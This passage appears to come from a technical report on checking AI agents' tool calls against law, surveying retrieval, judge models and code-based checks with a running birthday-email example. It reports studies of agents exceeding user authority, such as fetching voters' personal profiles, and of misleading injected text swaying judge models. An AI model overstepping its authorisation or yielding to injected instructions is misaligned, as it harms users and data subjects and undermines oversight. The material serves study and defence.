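NOWJ, the team of Ngo and colleagues, ranked articles by the cosine similarity between embeddings and returned the top 20. The search had perfect recall but scored 0.22 on F2, a variant of the F1 score that gives recall more weight. Together, these figures imply that only about one returned article in twenty was relevant. The JNLP team matched that recall while returning far fewer irrelevant articles.

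Finding the relevant articles seems to be a solved problem for small codes, since a search that returns 20 of 725 articles can find practically all of them. Keyword search does almost as well. Alshehri and colleagues describe a BM25 system that found 94% to 98% of the relevant articles. It matched pairs of neighbouring characters because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words.

Ngo and colleagues credit re-ranking for the better answers in run 1. But run 1 also used a different language model to answer the questions, Qwen3-235B instead of DeepSeek-R1. The BM25 system's accuracy on the same retrieved articles rose from 79.3% to 91.5% after its developers later switched to Qwen3-235B with a new prompt. The improvement in run 1 could therefore have come largely from the language model.

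Results are much worse when ordinary people ask the questions. *LexPath* (Liu, Zhuge and Chen, 2026) compared search methods on four sets of questions. The table gives recall at 5.

| Questions | Articles searched | BM25 | Embeddings (BGE-M3) | Both combined | LexPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay questions to legal advisers in China (STARD) | 55,348 | 37.5% | 47.5% | 45.7% | 56.3% |
| Conversations with legal advisers in China (LexRAG) | 17,228 | 13.7% | 23.6% | 20.5% | 32.5% |
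| Training materials for Chinese market regulators | 56,982 | 72.3% | 72.5% | 77.8% | 93.0% |
| Japanese bar exam (COLIEE) | 725 | 73.9% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 86.2% |

Wording is a more likely cause of the pattern than corpus size, because the training materials have the largest corpus and still have high scores. Professional questions use the vocabulary of the law, so BM25 does as well on them as embeddings do. People who ask for advice describe what happened to them in everyday language, and on their questions embeddings score about ten points higher. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) also found that embeddings beat BM25 on questions about Korean statutes, and attributes this to the difference between users' wording and the law's.

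The top five results from even the best method left out over 40% of the right articles for the lay questions in STARD. A compliance check would return more than five provisions, which should raise recall, but few companies would accept such a low starting point.

LexPath's gains come from three additions. First, a language model writes a short legal analysis of the question, and the system adds the legal terms from that analysis to the keyword search. Second, Liu and colleagues trained the embedding model on pairs of articles that are easy to confuse because they cite each other or have similar rank in the legal hierarchy. Third, a language model sorts questions and articles by function, such as defining a term, setting conditions, imposing a consequence or setting out a procedure, and the system favours articles with the same function as the question. In one of their examples, the right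 article set a penalty, but an ordinary search ranked articles on how to impose penalties highest.

Adding legal terms does not always help. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) searched 82,508 articles of Polish law with questions from state exams and found that rewriting the questions did not improve the results, probably because they already shared many words with the law. The paper lists this overlap as a limitation, since questions written from the text of the law make a search look better than it is.

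### From questions to tool calls

A tool call is even further from the language of the law than a layperson's question. Someone who asks a lawyer for advice already suspects a legal problem and describes the facts that seem important. A call to `send_email` contains no question, and even the full description of the action consists of facts, with few legal terms.

A single action also tends to involve more provisions than the bar exam questions, which typically need one or two articles from one code. The birthday email involves six provisions from two laws. *LegalMALR* (2026) points out that one query is often not enough when it contains several hidden issues under different provisions.

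Another difference is that every question in these benchmarks has an answer in the corpus, while many of an agent's calls, such as looking up the price of a product, may involve no relevant provision. The search will return its top 20 provisions anyway, and the judge model must reject all of them. Recall doesn't measure this problem, because it counts only the provisions that should have appeared. Nobody seems to have published recall figures for tool calls, so the exam results are best read as showing what a search can do under favourable conditions.

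A program can narrow the gap by turning each fact in the description into its own query, in legal language. For the birthday email, the queries might look like this:

| Fact in the description | Query | Provision it should find |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing email to a private person, with no consent on record | direct marketing by electronic mail, prior consent | ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(1) |
| The recipient is a past customer | address obtained in a sale, own similar products, opportunity to object | ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(2) |
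| The shop collected the date of birth for an age check | further processing for an incompatible purpose | GDPR, Art. 5(1)(b) |
| The email uses the date of birth | data limited to what is necessary | GDPR, Art. 5(1)(c) |
| No consent to the use of the date of birth | lawful ground for processing | GDPR, Art. 6 |
| No objection on record | right to object to direct marketing | GDPR, Art. 21 |

The program then merges the results, keeping at least the top few from each query so that the four queries about data don't crowd out the two about email. A language model can write such queries, but only for issues it recognises, so the plain description should stay in the search as one more query.

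Following explicit references between provisions can also help. *Beyond Case Law* found that this recovered relevant articles that embedding search had missed. On the same Korean questions, merging the embedding results with a weaker keyword ranking brought no consistent benefit and slightly lowered recall. A combination of methods is therefore worth testing on a company's own corpus before the company adopts it.

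### Matching by category

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, the closest published work to matching an agent's actions with provisions, uses no similarity search. It studies agents that exceed their authority without anyone attacking or misleading them. Its 648 test tasks contain 3,911 "drift points", which are tool calls that would help with the task but go beyond what the user authorised. In one task, a user asks for a poll to schedule a meeting. The agent needs only the vote totals, but it can also fetch the names, addresses and profiles of everyone who voted.

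To link these calls to law, the researchers first built a registry of legal provisions. A language model read eleven laws and guidelines from the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong, and extracted every provision that could be used directly to find such a call in violation. It left out definitions, procedures, scope clauses, and clauses that only set penalties. The resulting registry has 150 provisions, 32 of them from the GDPR.

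The researchers then sorted the provisions into categories of duty that cut across the four jurisdictions. "Data minimisation", for example, includes Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR and its counterparts in China and Hong Kong. The matching itself had two steps, both carried out by Qwen3-235B:

1. The model received the user's request, the tool call and an explanation of why the call goes too far. It chose one to three of 25 categories.
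2. The model received the full text of every provision in those categories. It kept those that were directly relevant, at most five, and wrote a justification. It could also keep none.

For the poll, the obvious choice is data minimisation, and the model would then read the provisions in that category. This method avoids the weaknesses of embeddings because a language model reads the text of each candidate. But the model still has to search for the right categories. If it picks the wrong ones in step 1, the right provision is missing from step 2, and no later step can recover it.

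After the researchers had removed some provisions from the analysis, 2,525 of the 3,911 drift points (65%) still had at least one. The share depended heavily on the type of drift:

| Type of drift | Example | Points with a provision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reading records that the task doesn't need | 99.2% |
| Scope | Sending calendar invitations that nobody asked for | 55.1% |
| Time | Scheduling a later reminder for a one-off task | 49.6% |
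| Tool | Using a tool for more than its authorised purpose | 35.2% |

The researchers warn against concluding that the law does not regulate the other calls. The figures measure the coverage of their mapping, and most of the registry is data protection law. A missing match can mean that no law applies, that the law is not in the registry, or that the model overlooked a provision, and the figures don't show which. For example, the registry doesn't include the ePrivacy Directive, so this method could link the birthday email to the rule on reusing data but not to the ban on marketing without consent.

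The 99.2% for data drift is also partly due to the study's design. The model received a label for each drift point that gave the kind of violation. Two of the four possible labels, "data minimization" and "purpose limitation", come from Article 5(1) of the GDPR and are also the names of two of the categories. A program that checks a live agent doesn't have such a label, because its task is to work out whether there is a violation. The study also matched only known overreach, so it doesn't show how many provisions the model would attach to a harmless call.

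The model also linked some drift points to the EU's AI Act, but every article it cited binds only providers or deployers of high-risk AI systems. The researchers therefore dropped all 19 AI Act provisions, along with one from Chinese guidelines that are not legally binding, which left 130. The model had evidently matched on the conduct the articles describe without accounting for whom they bind. A program that stored this information for each provision could have excluded the articles before the matching began.

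In its appendix on matching, the paper reports only automatic checks. Software confirmed that each category existed, that each provision came from the registry and the chosen categories, and that no drift point had more than five. These checks catch invented provisions but not irrelevant ones. One person also reviewed 20 of the 648 tasks, checking the wording of the request, whether the agent could finish the task without overreach, the quality of the drift points, the consistency of the test environment and the criteria for success. This review did not cover the legal matches, so the study doesn't show how many of them a lawyer would accept or how many provisions the model missed.

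The researchers state that the mapping doesn't establish a legal violation, nor that the laws of several jurisdictions apply at the same time. The second caveat affects how to read one of their headline figures, that 93.5% of the legally matched runs with drift map to provisions from more than one jurisdiction. The categories group similar duties from different countries, so when the model chooses one category, it gets the European, Chinese and Hong Kong versions of the same rule. A shop that serves customers only in the EU would have to discard most of those matches before it labelled any of them.

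## Deciding whether a provision's conditions are met

The search returns a few provisions that may bear on the proposed action. For each one, the checker has to decide which elements the facts satisfy. It can do this in three ways:

- Ask a judge model one question about the whole provision.
- Ask a judge model a separate question about each element.
- Use code to combine the answers, and to settle any element that needs only a lookup or a calculation.

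### One question about the whole provision

In the simplest check, the judge model receives the description of the birthday email and Articles 13(1) and 13(2) of the ePrivacy Directive, and chooses a label. A good answer would be "partial", with a list of the facts that are still unknown. But the model might instead answer that the email is lawful because Anna is a past customer who never objected, or unlawful because she never consented. Each reason is true but incomplete, and a single label doesn't show which conditions the model considered.

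Judge models do well when the question contains all the facts, but they can still answer incorrectly when they have the right law. In the COLIEE bar exam task, four entries found every relevant article yet got between 4 and 12 of the 82 questions wrong.

COLIEE's exam questions include the facts needed to answer them, and the answer is always yes or no, with no option for a partial match. Descriptions of tool calls often lack a decisive fact, so COLIEE scores are weak evidence of whether a judge model would detect that nobody has checked the old checkout page.

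### One question about each element

The checker can instead split the two paragraphs into separate questions. The answers below assume that the shop itself lawfully collected Anna's address.

| Question | Answer for the birthday email |
|---|---|
| Is the message direct marketing by email? | Yes |
| Is the recipient a private person? | Yes |
| Did she consent beforehand? | No |
| Did this shop get her address during a sale? | Yes |
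| Does the message advertise the shop's own similar products? | Unknown |
| Could she refuse marketing when she gave the address? | Unknown |
| Can she refuse in this message? | Unknown |
| Has she refused? | No |

This makes it harder to overlook the checkout page, because the question about it needs its own answer. The shop also gets a list of what to look up.

Real cases show that a language model asked a single question can miss a violation. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean agency that outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020. The law requires that people can look up the details of such outsourcing at any time, but the agency didn't publish them on its website until October 2021. A language model cited the publication and classified the agency as compliant, without accounting for the previous 16 months. In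 another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted a consent form that employees had signed, although the form left out two mandatory items, the retention period and the right to refuse.

Asking separate questions also creates more chances for error. Some errors don't change the label, but one wrong "yes" about consent is enough to clear an unlawful email.

### Combining the answers in code

Someone still has to turn eight answers into a label. A judge model can do it, but code does it the same way every time. The code needs three values, true, false and unknown:

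```
exception = all_of(got_address_in_sale,     # true
                   own_similar_products,    # unknown
                   could_refuse_at_sale,    # unknown
                   can_refuse_in_message,   # unknown
                   not(has_refused))        # true

breach    = all_of(marketing_email,         # true
                   private_person,          # true
                   not(has_consented),      # true
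                   not(exception))          # unknown
```

The function `all_of` returns false if any part is false. Otherwise, it returns unknown if any part is unknown and true if every part is true. Negating unknown gives unknown. For Anna, `exception` is unknown, so `breach` is unknown too, and Article 13(1) is a partial match.

Suppose the shop finds that the old checkout page offered no way to refuse. Then `exception` is false whatever the other two answers are, `breach` is true, and the match is conflicting. The program should therefore settle the easiest unknowns first. Looking up a saved page may make it unnecessary to use the judge model for the harder question of whether two products are similar.

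Code can't correct a wrong answer from the judge model or apply an exception that nobody wrote into it. C-Trace's formulas, for example, left out Article 13(2).

### Hundreds of questions in one pass

Splitting every provision into questions creates a long list. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, used a language model to estimate that about 2,100 provisions applied to MyCity, New York City's chatbot for businesses. Most of these provisions were irrelevant to any one conversation.

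They propose a small model, called a verifier foundation model (VFM), that handles many questions, or criteria, at once. It processes the background and the agent's action once, stores the result, and then processes each criterion against it. The design prevents the criteria from influencing one another, so the answer to one stays the same however many others the company adds. For each criterion, a final layer gives the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "not applicable". The model saves time by not writing an explanation.

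VFM-4B, the version with four billion parameters, evaluated 1,000 short criteria against about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text in 1.81 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 processor. An ordinary judge model of the same size would have taken an estimated 6.8 seconds on the same software. The advantage comes more from how the model is served than from its training, since a general model limited to one-token answers was just as fast on other serving software that also reuses the shared text.

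At this speed, a company with a few hundred provisions could skip the search and check them all. But checking more criteria produces more false alarms. If each criterion wrongly flags one action in 200, 1,000 criteria will produce about five false alarms per action.

#### How accurate it is

Language models wrote the criteria and labels for all 393,531 of the VFM's training examples. To check the labels, three of the researchers labelled 75 examples themselves without seeing the models' answers. The final comparison covered 69 of these, and the training label matched the human majority in 88.4% of them. Errors in the labels carry over to the model. A version trained on an earlier, less accurate set of labels repeated all nine labelling errors that the audit had confirmed.

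The main test by Pitis and colleagues used 52 criteria from five sets of rules. Three sets appeared in training: Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, Article 13 of the GDPR, and a US rule on investment advice. The other two, on US health privacy and payment card security, did not. The table compares VFM-4B with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has since been succeeded by newer models. It also includes a separate test on 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits.

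| Measure | VFM-4B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, rules seen in training | 88.8% | 83.9% |
| Right answers, health and payment conversations | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Violations found, rules seen in training | 87.4% | 77.9% |
| Violations found, health and payment conversations | 73.0% | 75.5% |
| Violations found, real insurance calls | 75.1% | 86.1% |
| Alarms that were right, real insurance calls | 82.4% | 60.2% |

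VFM-4B gave more right answers overall than GPT-5.4, but it found fewer violations when the rules were new or the conversations were real. On the insurance calls, it marked 19% of the violations as satisfied, usually with high confidence. Missed violations matter most in a compliance check, so VFM-4B's overall accuracy overstates how well it does this task.

The comparison on familiar rules was also uneven, because VFM-4B had learned when each rule applies from 2,247 labelled examples, while GPT-5.4 had to work that out from the wording of the criterion. Without such examples, a variant of VFM-4B scored only 68.3%. The conversations were synthetic, and a language model drafted the labels. In a separate audit of 75 of these labels, most of the human annotators disagreed with nine, even after receiving the conditions that trigger each rule.

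#### What "not applicable" hides

Pitis and colleagues point out that "not applicable" can mean either that the rule doesn't apply, or that it applies but the text doesn't show whether the agent complied. A company can ignore the rule in the first case but may need a person to review the second.

For the birthday email, the checker would mark "Could the customer refuse marketing when she gave her address?" as "not applicable" because the description doesn't contain the answer. It would give the same verdict for a criterion about hospital records. The checker could then record a partial match as "does not apply".

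The suggested remedy is to test preconditions with separate criteria. If one criterion establishes that the shop relies on the exception for existing customers, "not applicable" on the checkout criterion can only mean that the fact is missing. The published scores don't show how well this would work, because all 304 "not applicable" labels in the test on familiar rules, and all 140 in the insurance test, marked rules that didn't apply rather than missing facts.

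#### What splitting a rule changes

The VFM checks only the questions it receives, so its coverage of a law depends on how well somebody translated the law into questions. Pitis and colleagues leave a general method for automating and validating that translation to future work.

The effect of splitting rules into questions was measured on DynaBench, a test of rule-following with 543 conversations and about 14 rules per conversation. The task is to detect whether the agent broke any of the rules. GPT-5.4 turned each rule into an average of 1.5 questions.

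| Model | F1 with whole rules | F1 with split rules |
|---|---|---|
| VFM-4B (an earlier version) | 0.727 | 0.850 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a larger judge model that writes out its reasoning | 0.922 | 0.807 |

Splitting the rules into smaller questions helped the small model but hurt the large one. Part of the small model's gain came from having several chances to detect each violation. Gemma was less likely to report a violation when the rules were phrased as questions. A company should test both formats on its own judge model instead of assuming that smaller questions work better.

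Using the models together gave the best result, raising F1 to 0.946. VFM-4B picked the three rules the agent had most likely broken, and Gemma then judged those three from their original text. In a legal check, a fast model could likewise shortlist provisions by their elements, and a stronger one could then read them in full.

### LexGuard: provisions as logical constraints

A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. *Which Changes Matter?* presents LexGuard, which uses the solver Z3 to decide which articles of Chinese criminal law apply to a case.

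LexGuard first has language models translate the statutes into conditions, which it calls guards. Each article has a guard with three parts:

article guard = person ∧ interest ∧ conduct

The symbol ∧ means "and". The person part tests whether the article covers this kind of actor, since some offences apply only to state officials, for example. The interest part tests whether the case involves something the article protects, and the conduct part tests whether the act is of the right type. Each clause within the article then has a guard of its own:

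clause guard = elements ∧ thresholds ∧ ¬(any exception)

Here ¬ means "not". The elements include intent, harm and causation, and the thresholds cover amounts such as the value of a loss. If both guards are true, the clause applies and sets the range of possible sentences.

For Article 13(1), the person part would cover any sender, the interest would be a natural person's privacy, and the conduct would be direct marketing by email. Article 13(2) would be an exception in the clause guard. Testing the person separately could have prevented the mistaken AI Act matches in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*.

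Two language models then extract the facts. One acts as prosecutor and collects facts that support liability, while the other, as defence counsel, looks for missing elements and exceptions. Both must link every fact to a passage in the case. The solver tests the facts against the guards of the proposed articles, and if they contradict each other, it returns the conflicting items so the models can recheck the text. In the shop's check, the defence model would have the job of raising Article 13(2).

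Using GPT-5.2, LexGuard achieved an F1 score of 79.0% at selecting specific offence articles in a large set of Chinese cases, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5.2 alone. The improvement came from rejecting wrong articles. The share of selected articles that were correct rose from 70.7% to 81.0%, but the share of correct articles it selected fell from 81.1% to 77.1%. A compliance check with the same trade-off would raise fewer false alarms but miss slightly more applicable provisions.

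The gain was larger for articles that are easy to confuse, such as those on theft and fraud. LexGuard selected exactly the right articles in 88.7% of these cases, compared with 58.6% for the model alone.

Removing the solver did the most damage, lowering F1 on specific articles from 79.0% to 61.0%. Every version with one part removed scored lower than GPT-5.2 alone, some slightly and some by a lot. GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.9% in this experiment, more than five points below the baseline in the main comparison, so LexGuard's real advantage could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 points.

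Each case took an average of ten model calls, 107 seconds and 8 cents. Checking each of the 10,000 recipients of a birthday campaign separately would cost about $820 and take almost 300 hours if the checks ran one after another. The shop can avoid most of this by deciding once per campaign whether the message is marketing, and using code to check each customer's consent and objections.

The paper acknowledges that an error in identifying an actor or a condition can spread through the whole process, and that the system can't fully capture deliberately vague provisions. The system's output also has no label for a partial match. A checker could add one by running the solver twice, once to check whether the known facts prove that the provision applies and once to check whether they prove that it doesn't. If they prove neither, the match is partial.

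### Code-as-Auditor: provisions as programs

*Code-as-Auditor* is closer to a compliance check because its main tests concern privacy and AI law. GPT-5 translates each provision into a short program with three parts:

- The applicable condition determines whether the provision covers the case.
- The compliance condition determines whether the case satisfies it.
- The effect changes how other provisions apply, for example when one paragraph creates an exception to another.

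If a provision applies but is not satisfied, that counts as a violation, which corresponds to a conflicting match. The third part suits Article 13 well because meeting every condition of Article 13(2) can lift the ban in Article 13(1).

A second model call scores each draft program for five qualities, including whether it follows the provision's logic and whether it handles missing facts. GPT-5 then revises the program, for up to ten rounds. Without this loop, the code didn't run. But running 14 rounds lowered the F1 score by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 on Korea's privacy law.

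The program's conditions become a checklist. When a case arrives, a model rewrites each item as specific questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. It answers each question true, false or none, where "none" means that the case file doesn't contain the answer. The model found the 16-month gap in the facial image case by answering the question about time.

The table compares this method with asking the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, directly.

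| Law | Violations found, direct question | F1, direct question | Violations found, Code-as-Auditor | F1, Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96.0% | 46.0% | 84.5% | 90.7% |
| GDPR | 72.8% | 43.5% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Korean privacy law | 87.5% | 29.4% | 80.0% | 55.3% |

Code-as-Auditor also beat the best of four other structured methods, by about 3 points on each of the European laws and 12 on the Korean one. As with LexGuard, most of the benefit is fewer false alarms. The Korean figures imply that about 42% of Code-as-Auditor's alarms were correct, compared with 18% for the direct question. However, the direct question found more violations.

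The test most relevant to the shop used the US Telemarketing Sales Rule. Qwen2.5-7B was right 44.6% of the time alone and 92.0% of the time with Code-as-Auditor. GPT-5 alone was right 90.7% of the time, and the gap between 90.7% and 92.0% could be due to chance. The practical advantage is cost, because a company can pay to use a strong model once to write the programs and then run a cheap one on every action.

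Two of the method's limits matter when checking an action before it is taken. Kim and colleagues state that their loop confirms that a program is well formed but not that it preserves the statute's meaning, so a lawyer still has to read the program. They also resolve missing facts in favour of the accused, as the burden of proof requires in an enforcement case. Under that rule the birthday email would pass, since nobody has shown that the checkout page lacked a way to refuse. A checker should instead treat every answer of "none" to a decisive question as an open element and hold the email until somebody supplies the fact.

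### Which conditions can code settle?

All of these methods depend on sorting conditions into those that code can settle and those that need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement.

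Sorting a condition wrongly has different consequences in each direction. If code decides what is material, it may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice that materiality was never assessed. If a judge model checks the deadline, the firm pays for an unnecessary model call to compare two dates, but the expense appears on its bill.

Even a deadline can be checked by arithmetic only after someone has decided which event starts the period. In one of the Korean cases, an organisation had to notify people of a data breach "without delay". GPT-5 accepted as timely a notice sent soon after the results of an investigation, but the duty had arisen four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach.

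Rhodes tested whether language models can do the sorting themselves by having four models label 832 conditions as suitable for code or in need of judgement. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, such as a word limit. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the AI Act and US financial guidance.

The models also erred in different directions on different texts. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four on the regulatory texts, where it wrongly assigned only 1% of the judgement conditions to code. It was the least cautious on the rules of a credit company's AI agent, where it wrongly assigned 71%. All four models leaned towards code on the agent's rules. Rhodes attributes this to the rules' technical wording, since a condition that mentions a field called `customer_consent_logged` looks like a simple lookup.

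Requiring a unanimous vote helped on regulatory text, where code could settle 97% of the conditions that all four models assigned to it. But the models agreed on only about a fifth of the conditions that code could have settled. On the agent's rules, where the models shared the same bias, 7 of the 41 unanimous choices were wrong.

Rhodes then added a test of the code. The code may use only fields that the agent can't write, and its result must change when the relevant fact changes but stay the same when the record is neutrally reworded. This reduced the wrong choices from seven to three, but it also cut the number of conditions left to code from 41 to 20. The proportion of right choices rose only from 83% to 85%, so the main effect of the test was that the system left fewer conditions to code.

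The models in the study are old, a language model assigned most of the reference labels, and the agent's rules came from one company. Newer models may sort conditions better, but a shop doesn't have to rely on them, because it knows its legal corpus in advance and a lawyer can sort each condition once. For the birthday email, code can look up whether Anna's account is private, whether the consent log has an entry and whether the message contains an unsubscribe link. It takes judgement to decide whether that link is clear and easy to use and whether the products are similar.

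The rule about fields applies to the shop's consent log. If the mailing agent can write to the log, code that reads it only repeats the agent's own claim. The shop should let the checkout page write to the log and give the agent read access at most.

### Typical errors of judge models

The conditions left to judgement are exposed to the judge model's own mistakes. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, worked with legal practitioners to classify 27 kinds of error that AI agents make in legal work. They call all of them hallucinations, a word that usually refers only to invented content. Several are likely in a compliance check:

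- **Skipped exception:** the model leaves out an exception that decides the outcome, as it would by applying Article 13(1) without Article 13(2).
- **Invented provision:** the model cites law that doesn't exist, such as Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles.
- **Misapplied provision:** the article exists, but the model describes its content wrongly or applies it to the wrong case.
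- **Partial quotation:** the model quotes a rule on loan contracts but leaves out the words "between natural persons", which limit it.
- **Omitted fact:** the model overlooks a fact that matters, such as the defendant's position as a state official.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. Even the best combination made at least one of these errors in 89% of its attempts. This is not an everyday error rate, because the test's multiple-choice and other closed questions are ones that six models had failed in every attempt. The 89% also includes attempts with only one error.

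When agents answered a closed question correctly, their reasoning contained at least one legal error 68% of the time on average. A judge model might likewise label Article 13(1) "does not apply" because Anna never objected. If the checkout page offered her a way to refuse and the other conditions hold, the label is correct, but only by luck. Using the same reasoning, the model would also clear an unlawful email to a customer who was never offered a way to refuse. Reviewers should therefore compare the model's answers on each element, and not only its labels, with a lawyer's.

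Invented provisions are the easiest of these errors to prevent, because the checker can reject any citation to a provision it did not give the judge model. The checker can also require the model to quote the words it relies on for each element, and use code to confirm that they appear in the provision. This second check would not catch the partial quotation about loans, since every word the model quoted was in the provision.

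Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the law. *Which Changes Matter?* added misleading text to criminal cases, such as a fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 on its own kept its list of articles unchanged in only 6% of cases, and LexGuard did so in 26%. Adding or dropping a single article counted as a change. The misleading text was a deliberate attack, so harmless details probably have a weaker effect.

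A sentence such as "You agreed to receive our offers" in the birthday email could mislead a judge model in the same way, which is another reason to check for consent only in the log.

The way a case is presented can also distract a model, even without an attack. In a Korean case described as a data breach, GPT-5 focused on the security failures and missed a violation of the ban on processing residents' registration numbers without a legal exception. *Code-as-Auditor* found the violation because it tests each provision separately. A model could similarly miss the reuse of the date of birth in the birthday email.

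A model that never changed its answer would pass any stability test, so *Which Changes Matter?* also altered facts that should change the outcome. On cases where the applicable articles should have changed, LexGuard scored 84% and GPT-5.2 alone scored 74%. A shop can build a similar test from its own emails. Changing Anna's name should not change any label, but adding a refusal at the checkout should change Article 13(1) from a partial match to a conflicting one.

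## When the law is ambiguous or provisions conflict

Even when a judge model has every fact about an email and the full text of the law, the legal question may have no settled answer. Competent lawyers may disagree about what the wording means or which of two provisions prevails.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Example | The doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | EU AI Act, Art. 5: an exception for law enforcement | Do the words "lawfully acquired" limit this exception too? |
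| Vague word | ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(2): "similar products" | Is cheese similar to wine? |
| Standard | GDPR, Art. 5(1)(c): "necessary" | How closely must the data serve the purpose? |
| Gap | ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(2): no time limit | Does the exception still apply years after the sale? |

The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race. The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the same sentence also mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The grammar leaves unclear whether "lawfully acquired" limits that phrase too. If it does, the police may use such a system only on lawfully acquired data; otherwise, they may use any such system.

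A vague term clearly applies in some cases and is doubtful in others. The ICO's *How do we use consent to send marketing by electronic mail?* interprets "similar products" by whether people would reasonably expect marketing about the product, which depends on context, including the type of business. This test is also vague, but it gives a reviewer a more practical question.

Applying a standard such as "necessary" requires judgment. For example, whether the birthday email needs the date of birth depends on how broadly the shop may define its purpose. Legislators have to use vague words and abstract standards, as *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, so better drafting won't remove such terms.

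A gap is a situation that the drafters didn't provide for. The UK's version of the existing-customer exception covers addresses that a company obtained during a sale or negotiations for one. A charity that gets an address with a donation has not made a sale, and under the ICO's older guidance the exception did not cover fundraising. Parliament has since added an exception for charities, so the ICO's newer *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?* lists two. If a judge model had allowed charity emails before that change because they seemed as harmless as companies' emails to their customers, it would have created an exception that Parliament had not yet made.

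### Vehicles in the park

In the best-known account of vague words, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) adds bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers as cases where "vehicle" seems to fit but the ban seems unreasonable.

Hart argued that every general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of unsettled ones, a feature he called open texture. An official can simply apply the word to a settled case, but in an unsettled one has to decide whether the word applies at all, on grounds other than logic. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, since each definition uses general words with unsettled cases of their own.

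The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that people understand a rule through its purpose. Purpose can settle some doubtful cases. If the park rule exists to keep walkers safe and the park quiet, it doesn't exclude a stroller. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives a similar example, a child's motorised wheelchair, which breaks the rule's wording but doesn't defeat its purpose. Purpose can also cast doubt on cases that the wording seems to settle. Fuller asked about a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial.

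A provision's purpose doesn't always resolve an ambiguity, because the provision may have more than one aim. A bicycle is quiet but can injure a walker, so the answer depends on whether quiet or safety matters more. Article 13(2) also has two aims, to protect people from unwanted messages and to let shops stay in touch with their customers. Both allow a wine shop to advertise wine to someone who bought wine, but neither makes clear whether the shop may also advertise cheese to them.

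### Missing facts and unsettled meanings

A partial match can mean that a fact is missing and needs to be looked up, or that the law's meaning is unsettled, so there is no answer to look up. The birthday email has both problems, and the missing fact is what the old checkout page offered.

"Similar products" starts as a question of fact too, because the program hasn't checked what Anna bought or what the discount covers. Suppose the order record shows that she bought wine, which would explain the age check, and that the code is valid for everything in the shop, including cheese. The program now has all the facts, but it is still unclear whether the element is met.

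A fact can make an unsettled meaning irrelevant, which is another reason to look up the checkout page first. If every other condition of Article 13(2) holds, there are four possibilities:

| | The checkout page offered a way to refuse | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Similar" includes cheese | Lawful under Art. 13(2) | Conflict with Art. 13(1) |
| "Similar" excludes cheese | Conflict with Art. 13(1) | Conflict with Art. 13(1) |

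If the page offered no way to refuse, nobody has to decide about cheese. The shop can also avoid the question by limiting the discount to wine.

The record of each check should state whether a missing fact or an unsettled legal meaning made the match partial. The program has to look up a missing fact each time, because it may differ from customer to customer. An unsettled meaning is usually the same for everyone in the campaign, so a lawyer can decide it once.

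The facts of a case can also contradict each other, even when the law is clear. The order record might show that Anna gave the shop her address when she bought the wine, while the customer database lists the address as bought from another company. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six models tax cases with either a missing fact or two contradictory facts. The models mostly declined to answer when a fact was missing, but when facts conflicted, the strongest models gave the same answer as for the version without the contradiction and didn't mention the problem. The same models did report the contradiction when asked to check the input instead of solving the case. A checker can therefore ask the judge model whether the facts are consistent before asking how the provision applies.

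### How far models' readings diverge

When a language model turns a provision into a checklist, it must choose a reading of every ambiguous phrase, usually without indicating that it has done so. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) measured how often different models' choices lead to different outcomes, using ten provisions of EU law, including Article 6 of the GDPR and Article 5 of the AI Act.

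1. Nine models each turned every provision into a formalization, here a tree of conditions that leads to a yes-or-no result.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 aligned the nine trees for each provision by grouping the conditions that expressed the same legal concept.
3. For each pair of trees, a solver searched for every combination of facts on which the two gave different results.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 turned selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer could assess.

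Article 13(2) can illustrate the third step. Let s mean that the shop got the address in a sale, p that the products are similar, c that the customer could refuse at collection, and m that she can refuse in the message. Suppose two models produce these formulas for the exception:

A = s ∧ p ∧ c ∧ m

B = s ∧ p ∧ (c ∨ m)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The solver looks for cases where exactly one formula is true, and it finds two minimal patterns: s, p and c are true but m is false, or s, p and m are true but c is false. A lawyer who sees either case can tell that A is right, because the article requires both chances to refuse.

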